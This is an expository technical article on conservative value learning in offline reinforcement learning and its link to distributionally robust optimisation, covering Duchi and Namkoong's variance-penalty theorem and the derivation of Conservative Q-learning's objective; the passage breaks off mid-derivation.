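# Conservative value learning and distributionally robust optimisation in offline reinforcement learning

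## Learning from a fixed dataset, and optimising against a set of distributions

Offline reinforcement learning means learning how to act from a fixed dataset, with no further interaction with the environment. The learner tends to overestimate the value of actions on which it has little data. Conservative value learning, or pessimism, counters this by training value estimates to err on the low side where data is scarce. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a penalty on the values to the usual training error. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) originated separately in operations research and statistics. It compares decisions by their worst expected result across a set of probability distributions and chooses the best. Both approaches build caution into calculations based on limited data, and researchers disagree about whether they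 are the same idea.

### Markov decision processes and Q-functions

The usual model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for the next state $s'$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state. Following a policy produces rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$, and the discounted return is their weighted sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, with discount factor $0 \le \gamma < 1$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 69 steps ahead has about half the weight of an immediate one.

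The Q-function of a policy is the expected discounted return from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right].$$

Learners rarely compute this sum directly. They use the fact that the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next. The Bellman backup turns that identity into an update, which takes any guess $Q$ and returns a new one:

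$$(\mathcal{T}^{\pi} Q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')}\, Q(s',a').$$

To find the best policy rather than evaluate a given one, a learner replaces the average over $a'$ with a maximum, $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. Either backup multiplies the largest gap between two estimates of the Q-function by at most $\gamma$, so repeating it from any starting estimate converges to a single fixed point. This is $Q^{\pi}$ for the averaging backup and the Q-function of an optimal policy for the maximising backup. Both backups require the true transition probabilities. An offline learner has only recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and a next state, so it must replace the expectation with sample averages or a fitted function.

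### Why rarely seen actions look too good

The policy that collected the dataset is the behaviour policy, $\beta$. It might be a hospital's past prescribing habits or the existing version of a recommendation system. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) motivates offline learning with settings of this kind, because when patients or students are part of the environment, no accurate simulator exists and letting an untrained program experiment on them could do harm. However, learning only from a fixed dataset creates a statistical problem, which appears even with one state and two actions.

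Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) give such an example in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. Action 1 pays 1 on average and action 2 pays 0, and each observed reward includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The dataset holds $N-1$ observations of action 1 and one of action 2. The learner averages the rewards for each action and picks the action with the higher average. When $N$ is large, the average for action 1 is very close to 1, but the average for action 2 is a single noisy draw, which exceeds 1 about 16 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues prove that the expected loss stays above 0.075 however many observations of action 1 are added.

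Each average is unbiased, but the larger of the two is biased upwards because the learner keeps high draws of action 2 and discards low ones. For large $N$, its estimate for the chosen action averages about 1.08, although no action is worth more than 1. When it chooses action 2, the estimate averages about 1.5, although that action is worth 0. The problem gets worse with more alternatives. With ten worthless actions, each observed once, the chance that at least one looks better than action 1 is about 82 per cent.

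An online learner would also overrate action 2 at first, but it would then choose that action, collect more rewards near 0, and lower its estimate. The offline learner cannot try the action, so its error remains until somebody deploys the policy.

In a process with many states, the error also spreads between states. The backup for an optimal policy takes a maximum over next actions, so an inflated value in one state enters the target for every state that leads to it, and then the targets for earlier states. If every backup adds an upward error of $\varepsilon$, the total can reach $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or $100\varepsilon$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. Neural networks add another source of error, because their estimates for actions that never occur in the data are pure extrapolation. Kumar and Singh (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning*, show that standard algorithms in this situation produce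 value estimates of around $10^{10}$ in some cases, for policies whose true return was negative.

### Lower confidence bounds and coverage

The simplest conservative remedy is to rank actions by a lower confidence bound, an estimate minus a margin for sampling error, so that it lies below the truth with high probability. For a one-state problem with $A$ actions, Chen and colleagues use the margin

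$$b_a = \sqrt{\frac{2\log(4A/\delta)}{N_a}},$$

where $N_a$ is the number of observations of action $a$ and $\delta$ is the tolerated chance of failure. Take $N = 1000$ and $\delta = 0.1$ in the example above. The margin is about 0.09 for action 1 and about 2.96 for action 2. Action 2 now wins only if its single observed reward exceeds roughly 3.9, which happens less than once in ten thousand datasets.

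A short argument shows why this works more generally. Write $R(a)$ for the true mean reward of an action and $L(a)$ for its lower bound, and suppose that every bound holds. The learner picks the action $\hat a$ with the highest lower bound. Then $R(\hat a) \ge L(\hat a) \ge L(a^\star)$, where $a^\star$ is the best action, and so

$$R(a^\star) - R(\hat a) \le R(a^\star) - L(a^\star).$$

The loss depends only on how far the learner underrates the best action, $a^\star$. Jiang and Xie note that any other action can replace $a^\star$ here, so the learner does nearly as well as a good action that appears often in the data, even when the best action hardly appears.

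The same distinction in a full MDP needs a measure of how well the dataset contains what a policy would do. Let $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the discounted frequency with which policy $\pi$ visits state $s$ and takes action $a$, scaled so that the frequencies sum to one, and let $d^{D}(s,a)$ be the frequency of the same pair under the distribution that generated the data. The coverage coefficient of the policy is the largest ratio between them:

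$$C_{\pi} = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)}.$$

A value near 1 means the data closely resembles what the policy itself would generate. An infinite value means the policy would reach state-action pairs that are absent from the data. *Single-policy coverage* requires a moderate $C_{\pi}$ for one policy, usually the optimal one or another worth competing with. *All-policy coverage* requires it for every policy the learner might consider. In the thousand-observation example, the coefficient is about 1.001 for the policy that always takes action 1 and 1000 for the policy that always takes action 2. Picking the action with the highest average is safe only if both coefficients are moderate, whereas picking the one with the highest lower confidence bound requires only the first to be moderate.

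All-policy coverage is hard to achieve, and in some problems no dataset of reasonable size can provide it. Jiang and Xie give the example of a decision tree in which each sequence of actions leads to a different end. With two actions and twenty steps, there are more than a million paths, and however the data is spread, the coefficient for the worst-covered path is at least the number of paths. Pessimism is attractive in theory mainly because the guarantees for suitable conservative algorithms require only single-policy coverage.

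### Optimising against a set of distributions

DRO starts from a decision $\theta$, a random outcome $\xi$ and a loss $\ell(\theta,\xi)$. If the distribution of $\xi$ were known, one would choose $\theta$ to minimise the expected loss. Usually there is only a sample, and the obvious substitute is the empirical distribution $\hat P$, which puts equal weight on each observation. Minimising the average loss under $\hat P$ has the weakness of the two-action example, since the minimum favours decisions that the sample happens to flatter. DRO minimises a worst case instead:

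$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{P \in \mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim P}\,\ell(\theta,\xi).$$

The formula can be read as a game in which the decision maker picks $\theta$, and an adversary who knows that choice then picks the most damaging distribution from the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ (often called the "ambiguity set"). *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) identifies the adversary's inner problem as the main difficulty, because it involves optimising over whole distributions.

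Three choices fix most uncertainty sets in use. The centre is a reference distribution, typically $\hat P$. The shape comes from the way one measures how far another distribution lies from the centre. The radius $\rho$ says how far the adversary may go. In the notation of *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), slightly adapted, a divergence ball is

$$\mathcal{U} = \{P : D_{\phi}(P, \hat P) \le \rho\}, \qquad D_{\phi}(P,\hat P) = \sum_i \hat p_i\, \phi\!\left(\frac{p_i}{\hat p_i}\right),$$

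where the second formula covers outcomes that one can list, and $\phi$ is a convex function that is zero when the two probabilities agree. The choice $\phi(t) = t\log t$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and $\phi(t) = (t-1)^2$ gives the chi-squared divergence. Some authors put a factor of one half in front of the latter, which rescales the radius and leaves the family of balls unchanged. The order of the arguments matters more. A divergence is generally not symmetric, and *Distributional Robustness Bounds Generalization Errors* (2022) warns that swapping $P$ and $\hat P$ gives a different ball.

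Suppose a sample contains the losses 0 and 10 equally often, with an average of 5. Shifting the weights to 0.4 and 0.6 gives a chi-squared divergence of 0.04, so a ball of that radius lets the adversary raise the expected loss to 6. If 0 and 10 were returns, the adversary would shift the weights the other way and lower the expectation to 4. The problem is therefore a min-max for losses and a max-min for returns, and changing the sign of the payoff turns one into the other. A "worst case" is an upper value in the DRO literature, which mostly works with losses, and a lower value in reinforcement learning, which mostly works with returns.

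At radius 0 the ball contains only its centre, and DRO reduces to minimising the sample average. The effect of a large radius depends on the ball's shape. In the example, a chi-squared radius of 1 already allows all the weight to sit on the loss of 10, and a larger radius adds nothing, because the adversary can reweight the observations but cannot add new ones. In a Wasserstein ball, the adversary can also put weight on losses that nobody has observed. The Wasserstein distance, in its simplest version, is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. Moving the half of the sample at 10 up to 11 therefore gives a distribution at distance 0.5 from the original. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) points out that when the radius reaches the greatest distance between any two possible outcomes, the ball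 contains every distribution concentrated on a single outcome. DRO then becomes classical robust optimisation, which guards against the worst possible event regardless of probabilities.

The review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) uses "popping" to mean giving positive probability to an outcome that has none at the centre, and "suppressing" to mean the reverse. Whether a divergence ball allows popping depends on how the divergence is defined, although *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance* (2022) treats the absence of popping as a property of divergence balls in general. Putting a small probability $\varepsilon$ on an outcome whose probability at the centre shrinks to zero adds $\varepsilon$ times the limit of $\phi(t)/t$ as $t$ grows to the divergence. For the KL and chi-squared divergences that limit is infinite, so no ball of finite radius allows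 popping. For the total variation distance, where $\phi(t) = |t-1|/2$, the limit is one half, and a ball of radius 0.1 can shift a tenth of the probability to any outcome. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* notes that one can build divergence sets without the infinite limit.

Every distribution in a KL or chi-squared ball around the sample gives probability zero to a rare failure that the sample misses. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) prefers Wasserstein sets for rare events partly for this reason. If outcomes vary continuously, the true distribution lies outside every such KL or chi-squared ball, whatever the radius, so one cannot justify the ball as a region that probably contains the truth. Wasserstein balls require a meaningful distance between outcomes. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein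 Distance* (2016) found that they gave more realistic worst cases than one divergence, the Burg entropy, in a test with uncertain demand, where a demand of 11 is plainly close to a demand of 10. Two medicines, or two buttons on a game controller, may have no such natural distance. The restriction to sampled outcomes is a pressing problem for an offline learner, because the actions that most need caution are often missing from the dataset.

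DRO in this form concerns a single decision, and the robust MDP extends it to a sequence of decisions. In a robust MDP, the transition probabilities are known only to lie in an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, and the task is to find the policy with the highest worst-case return, $\sup_{\pi} \inf_{P \in \mathcal{P}} R(\pi,P)$, where $R(\pi,P)$ is the expected discounted return of policy $\pi$ under transitions $P$. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that for general sets even evaluating the worst case of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so probably no efficient method exists for all instances. Most work therefore assumes a rectangular set, in which an adversary chooses the transitions separately for each state and action (a weaker version lets it choose separately only for each state). If one unknown number governs the transitions out of two states, and a high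 value lowers the return from the first while a low value lowers the return from the second, the set is not rectangular and the adversary must compromise. With a rectangular set it doesn't have to, which makes the adversary stronger and lets the learner compute the worst case one Bellman backup at a time.

CQL lowers values through a penalty in the training error, and its definition includes no adversary or set of distributions. This raises the question of whether a learner that lowers its values is nevertheless optimising against some set, and if so, what that set contains. Any single lowered value is trivially a worst case, because an estimate minus a margin is the bottom of the interval between that value and the estimate. A set explains the method only if it defines what the adversary controls, whether that is how often actions occur, where they lead or what rewards they give, and if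 the same set accounts for the lowered values of all policies together.

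## Duchi and Namkoong's theorem: the worst case as mean plus standard deviation

Such a set exists for one kind of penalty, a multiple of the standard deviation of the loss. The set is a chi-squared ball around the sample, and the same ball accounts for the penalties of all decisions, with an exception that matters in small samples. A variant of CQL relies on this result, but it comes from supervised learning. In that setting, a learner uses $n$ independent observations to pick a decision $\theta$ with a low expected loss, and there are no successive states.

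### Penalising the standard deviation

A learner that minimises the average loss treats every average as equally reliable. So does the classical justification for the method. For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true mean at most $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$ above the sample mean with probability at least $1-\delta$, whichever decision produced the losses. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved a bound whose margin depends on the sample variance $V$:

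$$\mathbb{E}Z \le \bar Z + \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

With 1,000 observations and $\delta = 0.05$, Hoeffding's margin is 0.039. The new margin is 0.009 for a loss that was constant in the sample, and 0.052 for one that was 0 in half the observations and 1 in the other half.

Sample variance penalisation, a learning method motivated by the bound, picks the decision with the lowest value of $\bar Z + \lambda\sqrt{V/n}$. Despite the name, the penalty is proportional to the standard deviation. Maurer and Pontil illustrate the method with a choice between a decision that always loses 1/2 and one that loses 0 or 1 with a mean slightly above 1/2. Minimising the average loss alone picks the second, worse decision whenever a lucky sample brings that decision's average below 1/2, and the excess loss can't shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$. With the penalty, the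 excess loss shrinks like $1/n$. The penalised method also did better in a simulation with 500 alternatives, averaged over 10,000 random problems, although the gain was small compared with the lowest attainable loss of about 1/4.

The difficulty is computational, because the standard deviation of a convex loss is generally not convex. If a function is convex in $\theta$, its graph never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points, so every local minimum is a global one and standard algorithms can find it. Take the loss $|\theta - X|$, with $X$ equally likely to be $-2$, $-1$, 0, 1 or 2. Its standard deviation is 0.75 at $\theta = 0$ and stays at 1.41 once $\theta$ is outside the range of the data. This standard deviation is bounded but not constant, so it cannot be convex, since a convex function that is bounded on the whole line must be constant. Maurer and Pontil named an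 efficient implementation as perhaps the most pressing open issue.

### From a ball of distributions to a standard deviation

Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, obtained almost the same penalty from an adversary. Let $z_1,\dots,z_n$ be the losses of one decision on the sample, with mean $\bar z$ and variance $s^2 = \frac1n\sum_i (z_i-\bar z)^2$. The adversary replaces the equal weights $1/n$ with weights $p_i$ that are non-negative, sum to one and satisfy

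$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n (np_i - 1)^2 \le \frac{\rho}{n}.$$

The left side is the chi-squared divergence with the factor of one half. The radius is $\rho/n$, so for a fixed $\rho$ the ball shrinks as the sample grows.

Write $u_i = p_i - 1/n$ for the change in each weight. The changes sum to zero, and the constraint becomes $\sum_i u_i^2 \le 2\rho/n^2$. Because they sum to zero, subtracting $\bar z$ from every loss leaves their effect unchanged:

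$$\sum_i p_i z_i = \bar z + \sum_i u_i (z_i - \bar z) \le \bar z + \sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (z_i-\bar z)^2} \le \bar z + \sqrt{\frac{2\rho s^2}{n}}.$$

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second inserts the constraint. Both become equalities when the adversary changes each weight in proportion to how far the loss lies from the mean:

$$u_i = \frac{\sqrt{2\rho}\,(z_i - \bar z)}{n\sqrt{n}\,s}.$$

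Since $s/\sqrt n$ is the usual standard error, the worst-case mean is the sample mean plus $\sqrt{2\rho}$ standard errors.

This calculation has so far ignored the requirement that weights be non-negative. The lowest loss gives up the most weight, and its weight stays at or above zero only if

$$\bar z - \min_i z_i \le s\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\rho}}.$$

With $n = 100$ and $\rho = 2$, the condition requires the lowest loss to be at most five standard deviations below the mean. Suppose fifty losses are 1 and fifty are 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the lowest loss is one standard deviation below the mean and the condition holds. The adversary gives weight 0.012 to each loss of 1 and 0.008 to each loss of 0, and the worst-case mean is exactly 0.6.

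Now suppose that ninety-nine losses are 1 and one is 0. The mean is 0.99 and the standard deviation is about 0.0995, so the 0 is almost ten standard deviations below the mean. The formula gives about 1.01, which is higher than any average of zeros and ones and would require a weight of about $-0.01$ on the 0. The adversary does best by removing the 0, which gives a worst case of 1 and uses only about a quarter of the permitted divergence.

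The condition limits only how far losses may fall below the mean. If the second case is reversed, so that ninety-nine losses are 0 and one is 1, the lowest loss is only a tenth of a standard deviation below the mean, and the formula gives the exact worst case, about 0.03. For returns, the worst case is the mean minus $\sqrt{2\rho}$ standard errors, and the condition limits how far the highest return may lie above the mean.

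Non-negative weights also make the problem tractable. For fixed weights, $\sum_i p_i\,\ell(\theta, X_i)$ is convex in $\theta$ whenever the loss is, and the maximum of convex functions is convex, so the worst case is convex for every $\rho$. The formula with the standard deviation lacks this property because it can fall when a loss rises. If the single 0 in the second case becomes a 1, the formula drops from 1.01 to 1, while the true worst case remains at 1. The two objectives differ exactly when raising the loss on some observation would lower the formula's value.

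### The theorem and its conditions

Duchi and Namkoong's first theorem turns this into a statement about any random loss $Z$ confined to an interval of length $M$. For every sample and every $\rho \ge 0$,

$$\max\left(0,\ \sqrt{\frac{2\rho s^2}{n}} - \frac{2M\rho}{n}\right) \le \sup_{P}\mathbb{E}_P[Z] - \bar Z \le \sqrt{\frac{2\rho s^2}{n}},$$

where $P$ ranges over the ball of radius $\rho/n$. The upper bound is the calculation above. For the lower bound there are two cases. If $s^2 \ge 2\rho M^2/n$, no loss is far enough below the mean to violate the condition, and the formula is exact. If $s^2$ is smaller, the square root is less than $2M\rho/n$, so the theorem promises only that the worst case is at least the sample mean, which is true because the ball contains the sample itself. The error of the formula is therefore at most of order $1/n$, while the penalty is of order $1/\sqrt n$.

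The theorem's second half gives exact equality with high probability when the sample is large compared with $M^2/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the true variance. The condition printed in the preprint is essentially $n \ge 44M^2/\sigma^2$, which omits $\rho$, as does the condition in the journal version, Duchi and Namkoong (2019). The preprint's proof, however, uses $n \ge 44\rho M^2/\sigma^2$. The condition must depend on $\rho$ because the formula grows without limit as $\rho$ increases, while a worst-case mean cannot exceed the largest loss. The corrected condition is sufficient but far from necessary. It requires 352 observations for the even split of zeros and ones, where the formula was already exact at 100. A second theorem extends the equality to all functions in a class at once, provided their variance exceeds a threshold that rises with $\rho$ and with the complexity of the class.

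Later papers sometimes drop the condition. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) defines the chi-squared divergence without the factor of one half and uses a radius $\varepsilon$ in place of $\rho/n$, so the same ball has $\varepsilon = 2\rho/n$ and the worst case becomes the mean plus $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ standard deviations. The paper's lemma gives this as an equality for every positive radius, without requiring the weights to stay non-negative. The equality fails for the ninety-nine-to-one sample at $\varepsilon = 0.04$.

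### What the worst case certifies

Up to this point the adversary has only reweighted the sample, whereas the learner cares about the expected loss on new data (the population risk). Duchi and Namkoong's certificate doesn't require the ball to contain the true distribution, because it compares only the means. For a single decision fixed in advance, with $\rho \ge 9t$ and $t \ge \ln 12$, and at least $8M^2/t$ observations, they show that

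$$\text{population risk} \le \text{worst-case mean over the ball} + \frac{11M\rho}{3n}$$

with probability at least $1 - 8e^{-t}$. A confidence level of 95 per cent requires $\rho$ of about 46. With 10,000 observations, losses between 0 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the worst-case mean is then 0.048 above the sample mean, and the correction adds 0.017. With 100 observations the correction alone is about 1.7, and the certificate is empty.

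A learner picks its decision after looking at the data, so the bound has to hold for all candidates simultaneously. How much this raises $\rho$ depends on how many functions are needed to approximate the whole class closely on any sample. For a thousand candidate decisions, $\rho$ rises to about 105. For linear models with $d$ parameters, it must grow roughly like $d\log n$. The certificate also assumes that the observations are independent draws from the distribution where the decision will be used, and that the loss is bounded, since $M$ multiplies the correction.

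The same theorem bounds the risk of the decision $\hat\theta$ that minimises the worst case. Apart from terms of order $\rho/n$ and a small approximation error for large classes,

$$R(\hat\theta) \le \inf_{\theta}\left\{R(\theta) + 2\sqrt{\frac{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell(\theta,X))}{n}}\right\},$$

where $R$ is the population risk. As with lower confidence bounds in the two-action problem, the learner pays only for the uncertainty about a good competitor. If some good decision has a loss that barely varies, the learner does almost as well as that decision.

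An earlier line of work leads to a much smaller radius. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, build on empirical likelihood, the statistician Art Owen's method of forming confidence intervals by reweighting the sample. They show that every sufficiently smooth divergence, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives the same expansion to leading order as $n$ grows, and they set the radius from the quantiles of a chi-squared distribution. In the units used above, a one-sided 95 per cent bound needs $\rho$ of about 1.35 and a two-sided one about 1.92. The value of 2 in the worked cases thus corresponds to slightly more than 95 per cent two-sided confidence in a large sample, although the finite-sample certificate gives no confidence guarantee at that value. Here, a guarantee at a stated sample size needs $\rho$ of 46 instead of 1.35, which makes the margin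 nearly six times as wide.

Duchi and colleagues also treat dependent observations, which are typical of data recorded along a trajectory. The expansion still holds, but the confidence level changes because the ball reflects the spread of individual losses and not the correlation between them. If positive correlation makes the long-run variance four times the ordinary variance, a nominal 95 per cent interval contains the true value only about 67 per cent of the time. Duchi and colleagues restore the correct level by splitting the sequence into blocks and estimating the variation between blocks. Their exact coverage results also require a unique best decision. These results concern the lowest attainable risk, whereas the finite-sample certificate covers the risk of the chosen decision.

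*Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences* (2026) studies how many observations suffice to estimate the worst-case risk to a given accuracy, for divergences that, like chi-squared, penalise large probability ratios more than proportionally. The result is useful to someone who wants protection against every distribution in the ball, but it doesn't tighten the certificate for the ordinary risk.

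### Gains and losses against the plain average

Duchi and Namkoong constructed a problem, which they call contrived, in which the robust method has a provably faster rate than minimising the average loss. The task is to estimate the median from $n$ observations that are $-1$, 0 or 1, where 0 occurs with probability $1/\sqrt n$ and the other two values are equally likely. The right answer is 0. For $n \ge 20$, minimising the average loss gives $-1$ or 1 with probability at least 0.088, and the excess risk is then $1/\sqrt n$. The robust estimate's excess risk is at most $45\log n/n$ with probability at least $1-4/n$, but this bound is below $1/\sqrt n$ only when $n$ exceeds roughly 330,000. The loss also has to be $|\theta - x| - |x|$, so that the loss at the correct answer has no variance. Subtracting $|x|$ doesn't change which estimate minimises the average, but it does change the robust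 estimate, and in general one would have to know the answer to choose the right subtraction.

The penalty does harm when the better decision is also the noisier one. Suppose one decision always loses 0.5 and another loses 1 with probability 0.45 and 0 otherwise. With 100 observations, the second decision has the lower average loss about 82 per cent of the time. The robust learner with $\rho = 2$ chooses it only about 18 per cent of the time, and needs about 400 observations to choose it more often than not. Maurer and Pontil acknowledge this weakness but consider the situation somewhat unnatural. It seems quite ordinary in problems where a risky option is better than a cautious one.

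For smooth problems with large samples, the robust estimate has the same variance as the ordinary one but adds a bias of order $\sqrt{\rho/n}$, which depends on how steeply the standard deviation of the loss changes near the best parameter. In a correctly specified linear regression with normal noise and squared error, the standard deviation has zero slope at that parameter, so the bias disappears.

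Lam and Wang (2026), in *Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization*, show that the gains are also limited. They call an improvement first-order if the ratio of the new method's expected excess risk to that of the plain average tends to a constant below 1. Under standard regularity conditions, DRO, regularisation and related adjustments achieve this only if they use correct and suitably aligned side information and the adjustment does not shrink as the sample grows. A ball of radius $\rho/n$ with fixed $\rho$ does shrink, so its gains are at most second-order. The median problem is consistent with this result because its distribution changes with $n$. Even with a well-chosen radius, the benefit depends on details that a user may not know. According to Lam and Wang, a chi-squared ball can substantially improve least-squares regression when the data follow a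 Laplace distribution but not when they are normal, and the reverse holds for regression on absolute errors.

### Three experiments

Duchi and Namkoong first simulated a problem with 50 parameters in which the data are pure noise and the best parameter has zero variance. They ran 1,200 repetitions for each combination of noise level and sample size, and the robust method had a lower average risk than the plain one in every combination. At the highest noise level and 100 observations, the average risk was 0.71 for the robust method and 4.15 for the plain one. At 10,000 observations, it was zero to within rounding error for the robust method and 0.042 for the plain one. They note that the design favours their method.

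The second experiment's task was to predict whether an HIV enzyme would cut an amino-acid sequence. The dataset had 6,590 sequences, each with 50,960 features, and only 1,360 were in the "cut" class. The models minimised logistic loss, a convex stand-in for classification error, and Duchi and Namkoong averaged the results over 50 random splits into training and test data. Replacing the plain average with the robust objective at $\rho = 10{,}000$ reduced the test error from 6.39 to 5.67 per cent. The error fell from 18.79 to 14.65 per cent on the rare class and rose from 3.17 to 3.32 per cent on the common class. Errors on rare examples contribute heavily to the variance, so the adversary puts more weight on them.

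The third experiment classified 804,414 Reuters news documents into four overlapping categories, training on a tenth of the documents at a time and testing on the rest. Economics was the rarest category. In the test results below, precision is the share of assigned labels that were correct, and recall is the share of true labels that the model found.

| Test result (%) | Plain average | $\rho = 10^5$ | $\rho = 10^6$ |
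|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, all categories | 92.70 | 94.16 | 91.19 |
| Recall, all categories | 90.96 | 93.44 | 93.08 |
| Precision, Economics | 89.00 | 86.56 | 74.80 |
| Recall, Economics | 67.56 | 76.78 | 79.71 |

At $\rho = 10^5$ the model found many more Economics documents but also produced some false labels, and at $\rho = 10^6$ it produced many false labels.

In both classification experiments, the average logistic loss rose as $\rho$ increased, from 0.171 to 0.303 on the HIV test data. The theorems concern exactly this loss, so they don't explain the improvement in classification, and Duchi and Namkoong write that they can't explain it in the HIV case. The certificate isn't useful here either, because its correction term is more than six times the full range of the loss for the HIV models, with about 5,900 training sequences and $\rho = 10{,}000$, and more than four times the range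 for the Reuters models at $\rho = 10^5$.

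## The penalty as protection against a set of action distributions

In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) cite Duchi and Namkoong's theorem to connect CQL with DRO. Their adversary can change how often each action occurs in a state, but not the action's reward or the state it leads to. They restrict it this way because training evaluates the Q-function only at states in the dataset, but for whatever actions the current policy favours, including actions not recorded there. The errors that enter the training targets therefore come from the estimated values of unrecorded actions at states in the dataset.

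### Building the objective

CQL improves its estimate in rounds. For each recorded transition it computes a target from the previous estimate $\hat Q_k$,

$$y(s,a) = r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')}\, \hat Q_k(s',a'),$$

which is the Bellman backup with a recorded next state in place of the expectation. Ordinary training then picks the $Q$ with the smallest squared Bellman error,

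$$\tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[(Q(s,a) - y(s,a))^2\right].$$

This expression has no term for actions missing from the dataset, so a neural network can give them very high values without increasing the loss.

Kumar and colleagues first add $\alpha$ times the average of $Q$ under a chosen action distribution $\mu(a \mid s)$. Minimising the sum lowers $Q$ wherever $\mu$ puts weight. On its own, this term lowers values further than is necessary to avoid overrating a policy, so they also subtract the average of $Q$ under the behaviour policy, which raises the values of recorded actions. The full objective is

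$$\min_Q\ \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\left[\sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a) - \sum_a \beta(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a)\right] + \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[(Q(s,a) - y(s,a))^2\right].$$

The learner needs no separate model of $\beta$, because it can average $Q$ over the recorded actions.

When the Q-function is a table with one free entry for each state and action, the minimum has an exact formula. Setting the derivative with respect to $Q(s,a)$ to zero gives $\alpha(\mu - \beta) + \beta(Q - y) = 0$, since the frequency of the state cancels, and so

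$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right).$$

The formula requires $\beta(a \mid s) > 0$, which Kumar and colleagues assume for every action in their analysis. If $\mu$ gives weight to an action that never occurs in the data, only the lowering term applies to it, and its table entry falls without limit.

Suppose the behaviour policy takes two actions with probabilities $\beta = (0.8, 0.2)$, and $\mu = (0.2, 0.8)$. The ratios $\mu/\beta$ are 0.25 and 4, so the first value rises by $0.75\alpha$ and the second falls by $3\alpha$. The average value under $\mu$ changes by $0.2 \times 0.75\alpha - 0.8 \times 3\alpha$, a fall of $2.25\alpha$. Under $\beta$ the two changes cancel and the average stays where it was. In general, the average under $\mu$ falls by

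$$\alpha \sum_a \frac{(\mu(a \mid s) - \beta(a \mid s))^2}{\beta(a \mid s)},$$

which is $\alpha$ times the chi-squared divergence of $\mu$ from $\beta$, without the factor of one half. Kumar and colleagues build their lower bounds on the value of a policy from this fact, with $\mu$ equal to the policy.

Without the raising term, the two values would fall by $0.25\alpha$ and $4\alpha$, and the average under $\mu$ by $3.25\alpha$. Kumar and colleagues removed the term in three experiments with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The average return dropped from 1,866 to 1,028 on data from a single mediocre policy and from 1,563 to 865 on data from a mixture of policies. It hardly changed on data that combined mediocre and expert behaviour (3,628 against 3,610).

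### Letting an adversary choose the actions

A fixed $\mu$ lowers the values of actions that somebody picked in advance. The actions that most need lowering are those that the next policy will prefer, and these depend on the current values. A learner could set $\mu$ to its current policy and re-evaluate that policy completely after every change, but this would take a lot of computation. Kumar and colleagues instead let $\mu$ maximise the current values, subject to a regulariser $\mathcal{R}(\mu)$:

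$$\min_Q \max_\mu\ \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\left[\sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a) - \sum_a \beta(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a) + \mathcal{R}(\mu)\right] + \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[(Q(s,a) - y(s,a))^2\right].$$

Without the regulariser $\mathcal{R}$, the adversary would put all the weight on the action with the highest value. The regulariser makes it spread the weight across actions, and each choice of regulariser gives a different member of the CQL family.

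One choice is $\mathcal{R}(\mu) = -\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, p)$, which charges the adversary for moving away from a prior distribution $p$. To solve the inner problem in one state, define $\mu^\star(a) = p(a)\,e^{Q(a)}/Z$ with $Z = \sum_b p(b)\,e^{Q(b)}$. Then

$$\sum_a \mu(a)Q(a) - \sum_a \mu(a)\log\frac{\mu(a)}{p(a)} = \sum_a \mu(a) \log\frac{p(a)\,e^{Q(a)}}{\mu(a)} = \log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \mu^\star).$$

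The last divergence is never negative and is zero only at $\mu = \mu^\star$. The adversary therefore plays $\mu^\star$, and the maximum is $\log Z$.

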